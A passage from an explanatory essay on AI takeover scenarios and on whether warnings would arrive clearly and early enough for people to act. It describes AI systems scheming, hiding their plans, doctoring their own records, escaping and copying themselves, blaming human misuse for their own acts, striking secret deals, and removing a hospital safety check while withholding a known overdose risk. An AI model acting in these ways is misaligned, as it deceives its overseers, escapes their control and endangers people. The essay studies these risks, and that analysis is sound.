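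Christiano expects many people in his scenario to have a vague sense that something has gone wrong. Some will push for reform without knowing what to aim at. Well-informed people will disagree about whether things are going well, because everyone does get richer for a while and the AIs' growing influence looks much like ordinary corporate lobbying. There may be no point at which people broadly agree that something has failed. A country that slowed down its use of AI would fall behind the others. *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"*, from a LessWrong discussion of Christiano's post, compares giving up the technology to a more extreme version of living like the Amish, which most people wouldn't even consider.

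*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) asks why people wouldn't notice the change and coordinate to stop it. Its answer begins with the claim that institutions serve people's interests partly because people vote and shop, but also because governments have needed taxpayers and soldiers, and companies have needed workers. Payments for labour have made up around 60% of US GDP for over a century. If AI takes over the work, that share falls towards zero, and institutions have less reason to serve people's interests.

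People who live well on dividends or a basic income might see little to complain about, even as they make fewer and fewer of the decisions that matter. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so a worker who judged AI by her pay would welcome it for much of the transition. Kulveit and colleagues also compare the future of human culture to the present situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever, while their cultures remain marginal in the states around them.

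In the water strike, this kind of loss would happen if the company came to earn more from its other business. While it depends on the town, it has to give in if, say, half the households stop paying. As it earns more elsewhere, it can hold out against 70% of them, then 90%, and eventually all of them. The bills look the same throughout, so no household knows when the company has reached that final stage. After that, even perfect common knowledge can't make the strike succeed. Kulveit and colleagues describe similar losses of leverage for strikers whom AI can replace and for citizens whose taxes the state no longer needs. Rebels also lose leverage if they face an automated security force, because it has no human members who might refuse an order.

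Slow change also reaches people at different times. In Granovetter's square, someone who will join after seeing ten rioters has to see all ten at once. If translators lose their work this year and accountants lose theirs in three years, the translators may have stopped protesting before the accountants are ready to start.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh gave the wider distinction its usual names, decisive and accumulative risk, in 2025. Decisive risks come from an abrupt, dire event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, while accumulative risks come from many smaller harms that weaken society until it can't recover from the next shock. Her examples of these harms include manipulation, insecure computer systems, surveillance, economic disruption and the loss of rights. Each has its own victims and campaigners, who could all be right about their own problem without realising they have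 a common one. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and says that no single agent or defining event causes it.

Kasirzadeh compares society to a frog in slowly heating water. Real frogs generally try to get out, and Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks societies would too. Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh's scenario and *Gradual Disempowerment* both show societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The scenarios include feedback that worsens the danger but leave out feedback that slows it. People interpret what is happening to them and organise, and their opponents organise in response. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a social rupture even before the technology exists, just as customers in a bank run ruin a sound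 bank because they expect it to fail.

Jedlička's objection is a good one against the idea that nobody would notice the threat. It is weaker against the claim that people would notice but fail to stop it, because the gradual scenarios include more opposition than Jedlička allows. Christiano mentions populist movements and whole countries that try to stop, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that more competitive rivals will displace whoever resists. The disagreement is over whether opposition would have a clear enough target and arrive while institutions still needed people. Historical evidence can't resolve this, because every past society depended on human labour.

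### Blaming someone else

People can clearly see a disaster without knowing what caused it. In Christiano's second kind of failure, training produces some AI systems that seek influence for themselves and behave well as long as that helps them gain it. Occasionally one fails in public, as when an automated company takes people's money and disappears. People then understand the general danger but can't say how large it is. If they are good at catching small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one.

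The final collapse would probably begin during some other crisis, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems would fail and overload others, and frightened people would make things worse. To those living through it, this might look like any other breakdown of a complicated system. It might also look like a war between humans, because many people would probably side with the AIs. Survivors could know every event in the collapse and still not realise that AIs had taken over.

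AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, centred a later scenario largely on misattribution. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), three American companies are closely matched, and an AI called Agent-4 tries to escape when its makers grow suspicious.

At first, people correctly identify which AI caused harm. An AI called Neuro-2 updates the software that dispenses drugs in a hospital network and removes a safety check to make it faster. Four intensive-care patients die. Researchers read the AI's records and find that it had identified the risk of overdose but didn't tell the engineers. It acted this way because training had rewarded speed, not because it was plotting anything. People who were already angry about unemployment hold protests in several states, and Congress orders companies to hand over their leading models for testing. By the summer of 2027 the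 public is alert to careless AI, but the larger danger comes from a different system that hasn't openly harmed anyone.

Agent-4 helps Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. OpenBrain doesn't know about the theft, and the hackers don't know they had help. When a memo about Agent-4 leaks in October, the US government orders Agent-4 and a trustworthy rival, Elara-3, to test each other. Agent-4 has already doctored its own records, and it draws attention to everything suspicious in Elara-3's. The human scientists find the results ambiguous, though they judge Agent-4 more likely than not to be working against people. The President orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down, and the government publishes a redacted version of the report.

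Anyone in the world can now read the same document, but people come to opposite conclusions about it. Experts in Beijing ask their own AI, which is Agent-4's ally, to help interpret it. Most remain uncertain but lean towards thinking that Washington shut Agent-4 down because it wouldn't serve American ambitions. Agent-4 then spreads copies of itself across the internet and offers its services to political leaders in several dozen countries, giving them the same explanation for the shutdown. Over a dozen governments, including India's and Brazil's, refuse American inspections and start using Agent-4.

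Under David Lewis's conditions, a public event creates common knowledge only if people also know that they reason alike about it. The report is public, but it doesn't create common knowledge because one reader takes it as evidence against a machine and another as evidence against the United States.

Agent-4 then makes other people's crimes part of its plan. It helps hackers and terrorists, while some governments hire it to fight them. If somebody traces a crime back to it, it claims that a human user got around its safeguards. When a swarm of Iranian drones hits an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates, Iran says that it acted in self-defence. That account is true but incomplete, because two AIs are working to worsen what most observers see only as a conflict between states.

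The AIs estimate their chance of a successful takeover at only about 10% at this point, so they settle for a deal. Governments sign a treaty that pauses AI development, and the public hears that worries about Agent-4 were overblown. Only the highest levels of the US government know that the AIs have secretly divided up outer space and left humanity a quarter of it. Those officials fully understand the threat, but they accept the deal because the alternatives look worse. Kokotajlo found the scenario a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic.

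### Everyone knows and nothing stops

In some scenarios people do recognise the threat, but too late to stop it. In the "production web", which the AI researcher Andrew Critch described in 2021, companies adopt software that can do their managers' jobs, and those that automate most fully grow fastest. They trade more and more with one another, in goods and services that people struggle to understand. Shareholders get rich, and even worried board members can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or just keeping it content. Eventually people become collectively certain that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, but by then the companies are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The machines use up or ruin things that humans need but machines don't, such as drinkable water and breathable air.

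In Critch's story, people do come to recognise the threat together, but only after it is too late to stop it. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, also from 2021, Christiano imagines much of this recognition coming earlier. People train AI systems to produce results that look good to human judges, and use them to run factories, investments and weapons. Sometimes people discover that a result only looked good. Developers correct the training, and the next systems learn to produce results that look good under closer inspection. Plenty of people see where this is heading and say so, but a country that gave up its machines would be at the mercy of those that kept theirs. In the end the machines control the cameras and records that people would use to check on them.

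Better information can't fix this, because the situation is a different game from the water strike. Suppose two shipping companies are each deciding whether to hand their management to an AI. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both automate, each gets 1, after counting the harm to its owners as human beings. If only one automates, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Then the average payoffs are

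holding back: 3p

automating: 4p + (1 − p) = 3p + 1

Automating is better for each company by 1, whatever p is. A household in the water strike will join once it is confident enough in its neighbours, but a company here will automate even if it is certain that the other won't. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both companies could know every payoff, and each know that the other knows them, and still automate.

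Replacing the 1 with something far worse, such as extinction, might persuade two companies to stop, because each could see that its own choice mattered. It would do much less to persuade thousands of companies, since none could prevent the outcome by stopping alone. Critch's and Christiano's stories are therefore most convincing about races with many competitors. If two or three developers are far ahead of everyone else, recognising the threat is more likely to change what they do.

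### The scenarios side by side

The table applies the five questions to each scenario. The race ending of AI 2027 has two rows because people know very different things before and after the committee's vote.

| Scenario | What signs appear? | Who sees them? | Does anyone name the AI as the cause? | Does everyone know that everyone knows? | How much time is left? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert preparation (2014) | Good behaviour | Everyone | No | No | None once it acts openly |
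| Hidden AI population (2022) | Scattered misconduct, odd server sites | Companies, some authorities | Yes, but not its scale | No | Little, and people don't know it |
| Sable (2025) | An epidemic of cancer | Everyone | Not in time | Only about the disease | Too little to use |
| Race ending, the leak (2025) | Strange test results, a memo | Staff, then the public | Yes, on disputed evidence | Partly | About two months |
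| Race ending, 2028–30 (2025) | A boom, then mass death | Everyone | A few, whom others ignore | Only about the AIs' power | None |
| Hitting measurable targets (2019) | Good statistics, vague unease | Nearly everyone, dimly | Some people | No | It runs out unnoticed |
| Cascade of failures (2019) | Small failures, then collapse | Everyone | Perhaps not, even afterwards | Only about the collapse | None once it starts |
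| Gradual disempowerment (2025) | Prosperity, less need for people | Anyone who looks | Yes, often with approval | No | Until institutions can do without people |
| Accumulative risk (2025) | Many separate harms | A different group for each | Harm by harm | No | Unknown until the collapse |
| Competing AIs (2026) | Hospital deaths, a memo, a public report | The whole world | Yes, but countries disagree about its aims | About the report, not its meaning | Enough for a bad deal |
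| Production web (2021) | Companies that serve one another | Boards, then everyone | Yes | Yes, in the end | None by then |
| Repeated patches (2021) | One scandal after another | Many people | Yes | Largely | Some, but nobody can afford to use it |

Of the five obstacles, only concealment needs a scheming AI by definition. A sudden takeover usually needs one, because the AI has to hold back until it is ready, although a chain of merely fragile machines could also collapse with little warning. Gradual change needs no scheme, as Kulveit and colleagues stress, and can continue while each AI follows its instructions. People also blame the wrong culprit without prompting, though a scheming AI can encourage them, as Agent-4 does. Ordinary competition is enough to make recognition useless.

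Proof that every AI was honest would therefore rule out Bostrom's story, Sable and the race ending, but not the production web. Proof that one AI was scheming would most help people who are waiting to be sure of the danger, such as the six committee members who voted to carry on. It would help Critch's board members much less, because they could already see what was happening but had to keep up with competitors.

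## How clear must a warning be before people act on it?

In the race ending of AI 2027, six committee members vote to keep using Agent-4 because the evidence against it is inconclusive. If an AI had openly tried to seize power and failed, they might have changed their minds, because nobody on the committee could still call the danger hypothetical. AI safety researchers have argued for years over whether people will ever get such a clear warning and whether it would help much.

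### Is there room for a failed attack?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on AI 2027, argued in 2020 that a failed AI attack is unlikely. The AI would have to be strong enough to do the kind of damage that changes people's minds, but too weak to succeed. He thought this range of ability was very narrow, so AI development might pass through it without an attack.

Paul Christiano asked whether the same is true of humans. Hardly anyone could take over a country, but many people could commit a murder that frightens everyone who hears about it. He expected AI employees to embezzle money, AI assistants to threaten their users and AI soldiers to desert, and he thought such scandals would persuade most people that there was a serious problem. Part of the disagreement was about definitions, because Kokotajlo counted only events that would change the minds of half of current sceptics. Kokotajlo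 conceded that a series of small events could persuade people just as well as a big one, and that such a series was much more likely.

Christiano also saw that the scandals might not help. Companies could gradually train away every kind of misbehaviour they can see, until only patient treachery is left. People who had seen one AI steal money would then have to generalise, and suspect that its well-behaved successor might be planning something worse.

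Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, was more pessimistic because he expected most AIs to be copies or adaptations of a few expensive originals. If an original is deceptive, its copies will probably share its aims. An AI might normally risk a premature attack if it expected to lose its chance, for instance because its makers were about to replace it with a system that had different aims. A copy has less reason to take that risk, since its replacement will probably have the same aims. The copies can therefore all wait until they can attack people together.

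Rohin Shah thought this argument proved too much, because humans are very alike too, yet they don't put off lying until they can take over the world. They deceive one another all the time, and some get caught. Shah expected the same from AIs. One might give itself away through clumsiness, another might take a risk because it was about to be replaced, and a researcher or a rival AI might expose a third.

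Kokotajlo defended Hubinger's conclusion with the example of a mutiny. Like the revolutionaries in Karnofsky's argument, angry sailors keep quiet until there are enough of them to win. An AI would need to be good at taking over, deceiving people, and judging whether a takeover would succeed. If it learns to deceive and judge its chances before it can take over, its first attempt will probably work, even if all three abilities improve gradually.

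Shah agreed that this could happen with takeovers, but didn't think it would hide lesser crimes. He gave rough estimates for the warnings people would get, assuming that progress was steady and that nobody had solved the problem by the time AIs could do that much damage.

| Kind of warning | Shah's example | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, with some real damage | A cleaning robot knowingly sweeps dust under the rug | 95% |
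| Comparable to a crime | An AI running a company embezzles money | 90% |
| Huge news | An AI hides its plans from everyone and blows up a building | 60% |
| A failed takeover | | 20% |

The evidence since then supports Christiano and Shah on lesser misbehaviour. In laboratory experiments, AI models have lied to their testers and tried to escape from their servers, and in 2026 AI agents broke into real organisations' systems during tests. AIs can clearly misbehave in some ways and get caught. But these were not attempts to take over the world, and catching them reveals little about what other AIs may be planning, so the mutiny argument still stands.

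### The most impatient machine

The blogger titotal (2024) argued in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* that warnings are very likely if many AIs are plotting against people. The name comes from a video of an online game in which a player called Leeroy charges at the monsters while his team is still planning, and gets everyone killed. An AI that means to attack has to guess how much preparation it needs, and it can't wait forever because people might discover it or a stronger AI might overtake it. The first attack will therefore come from whichever AI most badly underestimates the task, however good the others' judgement is.

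In titotal's simplest model, 1,000 AIs secretly prepare to attack. Each needs 10 years to have a good chance of winning, but attacks after however long it estimates it needs. These estimates average 10 years, with a standard deviation of 2. The lowest of 1,000 such estimates is usually more than three standard deviations below the average, so the first attack most often comes after about 3.8 years. With 10 AIs, it most often comes after about 7.5 years. The first attacker has a decent chance of being ready only when there are about three AIs.

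In a second model, companies release AIs over five years, and the newer ones need less preparation and are better at judging when they have prepared enough. The median first attack came after 1.7 years, and the median attacker was 7.6 years too early.

titotal could make the AIs win by changing the assumptions. In one run, the releases took 50 years, the necessary preparation fell from 100 years to one, and the AIs' errors were small from the start. The early plotters were then still preparing when much better ones arrived. Cutting the initial preparation from 100 years to 70 was enough to make the first attack premature again. An AI that improved itself from harmless to unstoppable within days would also escape the argument.

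The weakest assumption is that the 1,000 AIs make independent mistakes. Copies of one model would tend to make the same mistake, which is a version of Hubinger's point. If 90% of the variance in their estimates came from their shared origin, the individual part of the error would have a standard deviation of about 0.63 years. The first of the 1,000 to attack would then do so only about two years before the average one, compared with about six and a half years if their errors were independent. The number of separately trained plotters is therefore what matters, and a few companies build most of the leading models.

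There is also reason to expect a plotting AI to be somewhat rash. Companies replace their models often, which gives it a reason to hurry. Models' abilities are uneven, so one that is excellent at breaking into a computer may be poor at predicting what people will do when they notice.

If titotal is right, the number of warnings should rise with the danger, because a larger number of plotting AIs would include more incompetent ones. titotal also expects warnings from AIs that mean no harm, such as a military drone that mistakes a paintball club for enemy soldiers. The company would call it a glitch, but titotal doubts that the public would care whether it was a glitch or a rebellion. If that is correct, a warning hardly needs to be clear for people to act on it.

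### Eight conditions

The 2026 LessWrong post that discussed the Minnesota water attack sets a stricter standard, listing eight criteria for a warning that leads to effective action. Its authors want an immediate halt to frontier AI development, without waiting for a disaster, so they have a motive to stress how warnings can fail. The post works through several possible disasters, two of which are in the table.

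| Criterion | A pandemic caused with AI's help | An AI-assisted attack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| **Likely:** it could plausibly happen | Yes | Yes |
| **Timely:** people can still prevent something worse | Doubtful | Probably |
| **Visceral:** it makes an impression | Yes | Yes, if it interrupts daily life |
| **Sudden:** people experience a moment | Yes | Doubtful, if attacks worsen by degrees |
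| **Unexpected:** it was not what people already predicted | Yes | Only if it is unusually severe, or the AI unusually capable |
| **Attribution:** people see AI as the cause | Doubtful | Fairly easy |
| **Backlash:** people turn against AI development | Unlikely | Unlikely, unless defences keep failing |
| **Response available:** a workable policy is ready | Depends on preparation | Depends on preparation |

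A pandemic would be more terrible, but AI's part in it might be almost impossible to prove. Someone who used AI to design a virus could split the work among several accounts and models, so that no single company's records showed what they were doing. AI would probably also help to develop the vaccine, which would give people a good reason to want more AI.

Two earlier cyberattacks, neither of which needed AI, show that disruption to daily life makes more of an impression than technical sophistication. In 2015 hackers mounted a sophisticated attack on Ukraine's power grid and cut off electricity to about 230,000 people for a few hours, but few people outside the security field remember it. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the south-eastern United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down anyway,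 and drivers queued to panic-buy petrol. This attack was cruder than the one in Ukraine, but it disrupted far more Americans' lives.

In a recent breach of nine Mexican government agencies, the speed of the code changes showed that the hackers had used AI. AI's role may therefore be easier to identify in cyberattacks than in pandemics. People could still direct their anger at something other than AI. If a hostile state shut down the water supply during an international crisis, most people would be thinking about that state.

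If an event had a 70% chance of meeting each of the eight conditions, and the chances were independent, it would meet all eight about 6% of the time (0.7⁸). This understates the chance that some warning will work, because the conditions tend to occur together (a sudden disaster is usually also a surprise) and an event that meets seven of them might still do some good. There may also be many events. If there were twenty, each with a 6% chance, there would be a 71% chance that at least one succeeds, provided that the failures didn't make people harder to alarm.

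Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, gives a shorter list in *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry*. An effective warning gives people information that they already know would confirm the danger, in a form they recognise quickly, and it points to something they can do next. This seems to conflict with the requirement that the event be unexpected, but Elmore's own experience suggests that people can be ready to interpret an event without expecting it so soon. She had studied the theories about whether a machine could ever master language, and had a fairly settled view of what it would mean if one did. She was still shocked when ChatGPT held a conversation with her, and months later she had left her job in another field to campaign for a pause.

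*What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* requires a convincing warning to involve an AI that is both technically impressive and clearly working against people. An AI that sometimes writes insecure code wouldn't qualify. Even a perfect demonstration could come after the point of no return, when people might be happy and unaware that anything was wrong.

### Learning the wrong lesson

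On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Americans had known for years that Soviet science was advancing, but this had made little impression on them. An admiral dismissed the satellite as "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch", but the public was frightened, because a country that could launch a satellite might also launch nuclear warheads. Within a year Congress passed a law that provided large sums for education, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled.

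Sputnik was sudden, visceral and easy to attribute, and it led Americans to compete harder with the Soviet Union. A clear demonstration of AI's power could likewise intensify competition over AI. The LessWrong post describes a hypothetical AI that writes software good enough for one drone to beat ten others in a dogfight. Military leaders would certainly notice, and most would want the software. Ukrainian commanders already credit ground robots with reducing their troops' casualties by up to 30%, so a public that sees armed robots at war may well ask for more of them.

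*Will there be warning shots?* (2025), from Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives another reason to expect people to learn the wrong lesson from a disaster. It argues that a superintelligence wouldn't attack clumsily enough for people to survive, so any disaster they learn from will involve a much weaker AI. Suppose a terrorist bypasses an AI's safeguards and uses it to make a biological weapon. AI companies could reply that they need to build a better AI quickly to defend against pandemics, or that a smarter AI would have noticed the trick. People already worried about superintelligence would see the disaster as a reason to stop, but others could find either reply convincing.

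People may also never agree on what happened. Elmore imagines an AI that kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it decided this would minimise costs and suffering. The news comes out one hospital at a time. The first explanation to reach the national press is a power cut, another hospital blames a software update, and one victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has settled on another explanation or lost interest. Some people then debate whether those patients should have been kept alive.

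The supplement also gives an example of a warning that had a large effect on the wrong target. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, which terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan had organised, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq. Some officials had wanted to do that beforehand, and the attacks gave them an opportunity. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that politicians could similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, if enough of them already wanted to. A warning can therefore succeed with poor attribution when powerful people have a response ready. (The example is hardly a recommendation, given how the war in Iraq went.)

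### What COVID-19 changed

Nate Soares, who posts as So8res, used the COVID-19 pandemic to argue that even a severe warning would do little. In early 2021 he had advised people in the effective altruism movement to treat the pandemic as a practice run for AI, and to do all they could to get governments to handle biological risks sensibly. He was most worried about gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses deadlier or more contagious to study them. Some experts had warned for years that such a virus could escape from a laboratory, and nobody could rule out that COVID-19 had come from one.

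*Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022) argues that if the world couldn't ban gain-of-function research after a pandemic that killed tens of millions of people, it wouldn't manage to halt AI. The ban should be far easier, because few scientists do this research, governments provide most of the funding, and hardly anyone profits from it, while AI has an enormous industry behind it. The paper concludes that the effective altruism movement had achieved almost nothing despite a valiant effort. The US government still funded the research, and Congress had dropped a proposed $30 billion for pandemic preparedness.

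Commenters raised several objections. Kokotajlo pointed out that COVID-19 is only one case, and that a government can fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one. He put the chance of sensible government action on AI at perhaps 10%. Efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons have largely worked, though this was probably harder than banning gain-of-function research because many countries wanted the weapons. Others mentioned the response to 11 September and the American programme to secure Soviet weapons after the Cold War. Governments and companies also fixed the millennium bug before it could do much damage.

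A commenter who had worked on pandemic policy in Britain remembered it differently from Soares. Influencing policy there had seemed easy to this commenter, who was disappointed that so few people were trying. Another commenter asked what the valiant effort had consisted of, since nobody had named any campaigns or policy papers.

COVID-19 is also a poor test of what a *clear* warning can do. Everyone could see the pandemic, but scientists still disagree about whether a laboratory caused it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that even a small chance that a laboratory killed millions of people should have been enough for a ban. They are right, but we still don't know how people would have responded to proof that a laboratory was responsible.

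There has also been some response, though it has been slower and more limited than Soares wanted. By 2025 the United States seemed inclined to end public funding of gain-of-function research, as noted in the supplement, though there was little global coordination.

A defender of Soares said he was arguing that dealing with AI would require governments to do better than they ever had, not that they always fail. On this view, the pandemic was the best chance anyone would get to see whether outside advisers could bring about that improvement. Another commenter recalled that the researcher Anders Sandberg had looked into past bans and concluded that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them. For example, manufacturers could replace the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and chemical weapons are of little use against a modern army. Sandberg's conclusion supports Soares's pessimism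 about AI, which a great many people want, but it also makes the slow progress on restricting gain-of-function research harder to explain.

Hubinger and Shah objected that Soares had the wrong audience in mind. They hoped a warning would change how AI companies behave, since companies could put more effort into safety without a new law. The head of a company who is convinced of a danger can order changes the same day, though competitors may not follow.

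Two commenters broke the question into steps. Thomas Larsen gave a warning less than a 10% chance of happening. If one came, he thought there was an 80% chance that people would respond by working harder on safety and more cautiously on new abilities, and a 70% chance that this response would be enough. Multiplying these gives at most 5.6%. Eli Lifland thought a warning much more likely, at 75%, but expected less from it. He gave a 50% chance that people worried about AI would have a good plan ready, a 35% chance that they would have the influence to carry it out, and a 5% chance that it would turn a disaster into a good outcome. Multiplying his four estimates gives about 0.7%. The last steps aren't quite comparable, because Lifland considered only worlds that were otherwise heading for disaster.

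Another commenter cited a prediction market that gave a 7% chance that some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. ChatGPT was released the following month, and by the next summer Hinton and the heads of the largest AI companies had warned that AI posed a risk of extinction.

### When alarms become old news

In 2022 a Google engineer named Blake Lemoine said that LaMDA, one of the company's chatbots, was sentient, and people ridiculed him. Yudkowsky and Soares think he was probably wrong, but they named a pattern after him. *The Lemoine Effect*, also part of the supplement, claims that the most easily alarmed person raises every alarm about AI too early, and others correctly dismiss it. In this account, nobody wants to hear the alarm again once better technology has made it reasonable.

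This is close to the mirror image of titotal's argument, in which the first AI to attack is the most overconfident one. Here, the first person to raise an alarm is the most nervous one. In both cases, people first learn of a danger from an extreme example, which may mislead them about the rest.

In the town with the metallic water, Mr Bell might have complained to the company in January about a taste that came from his own kettle. An engineer would have checked the supply and found nothing wrong. By March the supply is bad, but a household that rings to report it sounds like it is raising another false alarm.

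Yudkowsky and Soares point out that novels and television have long treated a machine's claim to have feelings as a bright red line. When real machines made the claim, they were imitating human writing, and it was reasonable not to believe them. Companies then instructed their models not to claim consciousness with confidence. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a "dull reddish-brown line" comes before the bright red one, and people get used to crossing it as it slowly turns redder. AIs that lie to their makers or try to escape have followed the same pattern. People once said that such behaviour would make the world take notice. When it appeared, it was rare and mostly in contrived experiments, and people could reasonably call it role-play.

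Elmore complains that even the specialists failed to act on one of these warnings. She says that before ChatGPT everyone in AI safety agreed that deceptive alignment, in which an AI pretends to share its makers' aims, would be a reason to shut everything down. Researchers at Anthropic then observed a version of it in an experiment. The researchers criticised journalists for misleading reports of the results, other experts argued over whether this was the behaviour they had feared, and the public got used to chatbots that lie.

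Several weak warnings can together be strong evidence, so dismissing each one separately can be a mistake. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that AI is seriously dangerous, then hears of ten incidents, each 1.3 times as likely if AI is seriously dangerous as if it isn't. One incident should raise the estimate only to about 13%, but ten independent ones should raise it to about 60%, because the factors multiply (1.3¹⁰ is nearly 14). A person who dismisses each incident as too weak to matter will still be at 10%. Many real incidents come from similar experiments on similar models, so they aren't independent and should count for less.

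People can also draw opposite lessons from a near miss. Gwern, quoted in a comment on *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry*, observes that some people hear that commanders nearly launched nuclear weapons in the Cold War and conclude that the world was lucky, while others point out that nobody launched any and conclude that the system worked. People who defeated a clumsy AI could split in the same way. titotal can't believe that they would stay complacent through a series of ever stronger attacks. That may be right if each attack kills more people than the last, but it is much less certain if the incidents are frequent and mild.

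Presentation can make a slow change easier to notice. The psychologist Rachit Dubey and his colleagues found that people shown a simple record of whether a lake had frozen each winter thought the warming climate was a more serious change than people shown a gradually rising temperature curve did. For AI, that might mean reporting whether a model can escape from a standard test environment, alongside its percentage score. It might also mean publishing one prominent report every six months instead of a worrying result every week.

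When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone, his resignation caused more of a stir than those of Geoffrey Hinton in 2023 and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, in 2024, according to Fortune (2026). If the Lemoine effect were as strong as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, Coxon's warning should have attracted less notice, because people had heard it for years from more famous researchers. But he spoke after a summer of AI incidents, which may have made the old warning seem less far-fetched. The effect is therefore better understood as a tendency that new events can reverse.

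### What surveys and past disasters show

Researchers tested whether a scandal makes people want stricter rules for technology in a survey experiment in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. They recorded people's opinions and later had some of them read press coverage of the 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. In all four countries, the coverage raised support for regulation and made the issue seem more important. Anger seems to explain part of the effect. Nobody had died in the scandal, but there was a specific company to blame, and people get angry at a company more easily than at a trend. The experiment doesn't show how long the anger would last or whether anyone would act on it.

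People can also change their minds without a scandal. In surveys of local officials in the United States, 56% wanted AI regulated in 2022 and 74% in 2023, after ChatGPT had made the technology famous. Support rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans. The share who expected AI's overall effect to be bad rose from 35% to 55%. These surveys can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the public warnings that followed it, but no AI disaster happened between the surveys.

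It is harder to learn from history how often such changes in opinion lead to new laws. AI Impacts, a research group, has catalogued past warning signs, including the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, and recorded how much harm each one did, how relevant it was to the activists' cause, and which policies it contributed to. Three Mile Island killed nobody directly but led to much stricter safety rules, so a warning doesn't need a high death toll to change policy. But the list covers only events that activists used to promote policies. It leaves out events that everyone ignored, so it can't show how often warnings lead to policy changes.

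Political scientists call such shocks focusing events, a term Thomas Birkland did much to define in the 1990s. In his definition, a focusing event is sudden, fairly rare and actually or potentially harmful, and the public and policymakers learn of it at virtually the same time. That last condition resembles the mayor's loudspeaker. An official who hears of a disaster along with everyone else knows that voters have heard about it too, and can't quietly put off a response for another year.

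Birkland found that the political response to a disaster depended heavily on who was already organised. Earthquakes in the United States tended to start a debate about preventing damage, because seismologists and engineers had been pressing for stronger buildings and could use each new earthquake to make their case. Hurricanes were just as visible, and nobody doubted what had caused the damage, but no comparable group was pressing for prevention, so Congress talked mostly about relief for the victims.

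This suggests that people can act on a less clear AI warning if they have agreed beforehand what it would mean. The data-centre engineers Nora and Tom needed only one email each from a dispatcher, because they had already agreed to cut the power when it came. Without that agreement, even a much more alarming message would have left each of them wondering what the other would do.

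## How early must a warning come?

A clear warning can still arrive too late for anyone to act on it. The email Nora and Tom agreed on would be no use if the AI had already copied itself to a third data centre that neither of them knew about.

### Too late before anything happens

Kokotajlo argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020) that people should plan around the point of no return, which may come years before an AI seizes power. In one of his examples, a company has a superhuman AI that is still confined to the company's computers, and nobody knows how to make it safe. Rivals will release their own versions before anyone can talk them out of it. People can then no longer prevent a takeover, though the AIs may need years to complete it.

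In another example, progress is slow and the AIs are fairly weak, but they earn so much money that no government can restrain them. He also imagines an AI that is good at little besides persuasion and has made public debate so tribal that no government will take the danger seriously. No AI has attacked anyone in any of these examples, and in the last two no AI can yet take over.

Those last two are less convincing, because a political obstacle can look permanent and then disappear within months, as communist rule in Eastern Europe did in 1989. Nobody can count on an AI that has spread across the internet to do the same.

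The point of no return also depends on what people are able to do. A payment strike is useless once the water company no longer needs the town's money, but households that can also dig wells have longer to resist. A government that already has a list of every large data centre and the legal power to close them has a later deadline than one that would first have to find them. Kokotajlo adds that influence might drain away over several years, and that this may already have begun. A single date is therefore a simplification, though a useful one for planning.

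The evidence that would convince people may come after that date. In 2024 the AI safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël said he had asked another researcher what would change their mind about the danger. The researcher's answer was an AI taking control of a data centre, which Charbel-Raphaël thought would probably be too late. He also cited a study by the forecasting expert Philip Tetlock that brought together people who disagreed about AI risk. The sceptics put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%. They said they would raise it to only 0.25% after a series of AI incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage, but to 1% if evaluators found an AI that could copy itself and avoid being shut down, abilities that could put it beyond human control.

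### What has to fit into the lead time

For a warning to be early enough, this must hold:

lead time > time to agree on a response + time to organise it + time to carry it out

Agreeing means that the people whose help is needed decide what to do. Organising means arranging the laws, money, inspectors and signatures that get people to follow the decision. Carrying it out lasts until the measure stops the danger.

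In the town, the mayor speaks in June and the damage becomes permanent in July, which leaves about four weeks. If the households need one week to agree on a strike and two to collect pledges, and the company then needs five to lay new pipes, the response takes eight weeks and the mayor should have spoken in May. The town could instead shut off the supply on the first day, drink bottled water, and argue about the pipes afterwards. A temporary halt like this can start long before anyone agrees on a permanent solution.

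Two earlier scares are dated well enough to show how long each stage can take. Grace cites both as risks that societies handled without a fire alarm.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in fridges and spray cans, would drift up to the stratosphere, break apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

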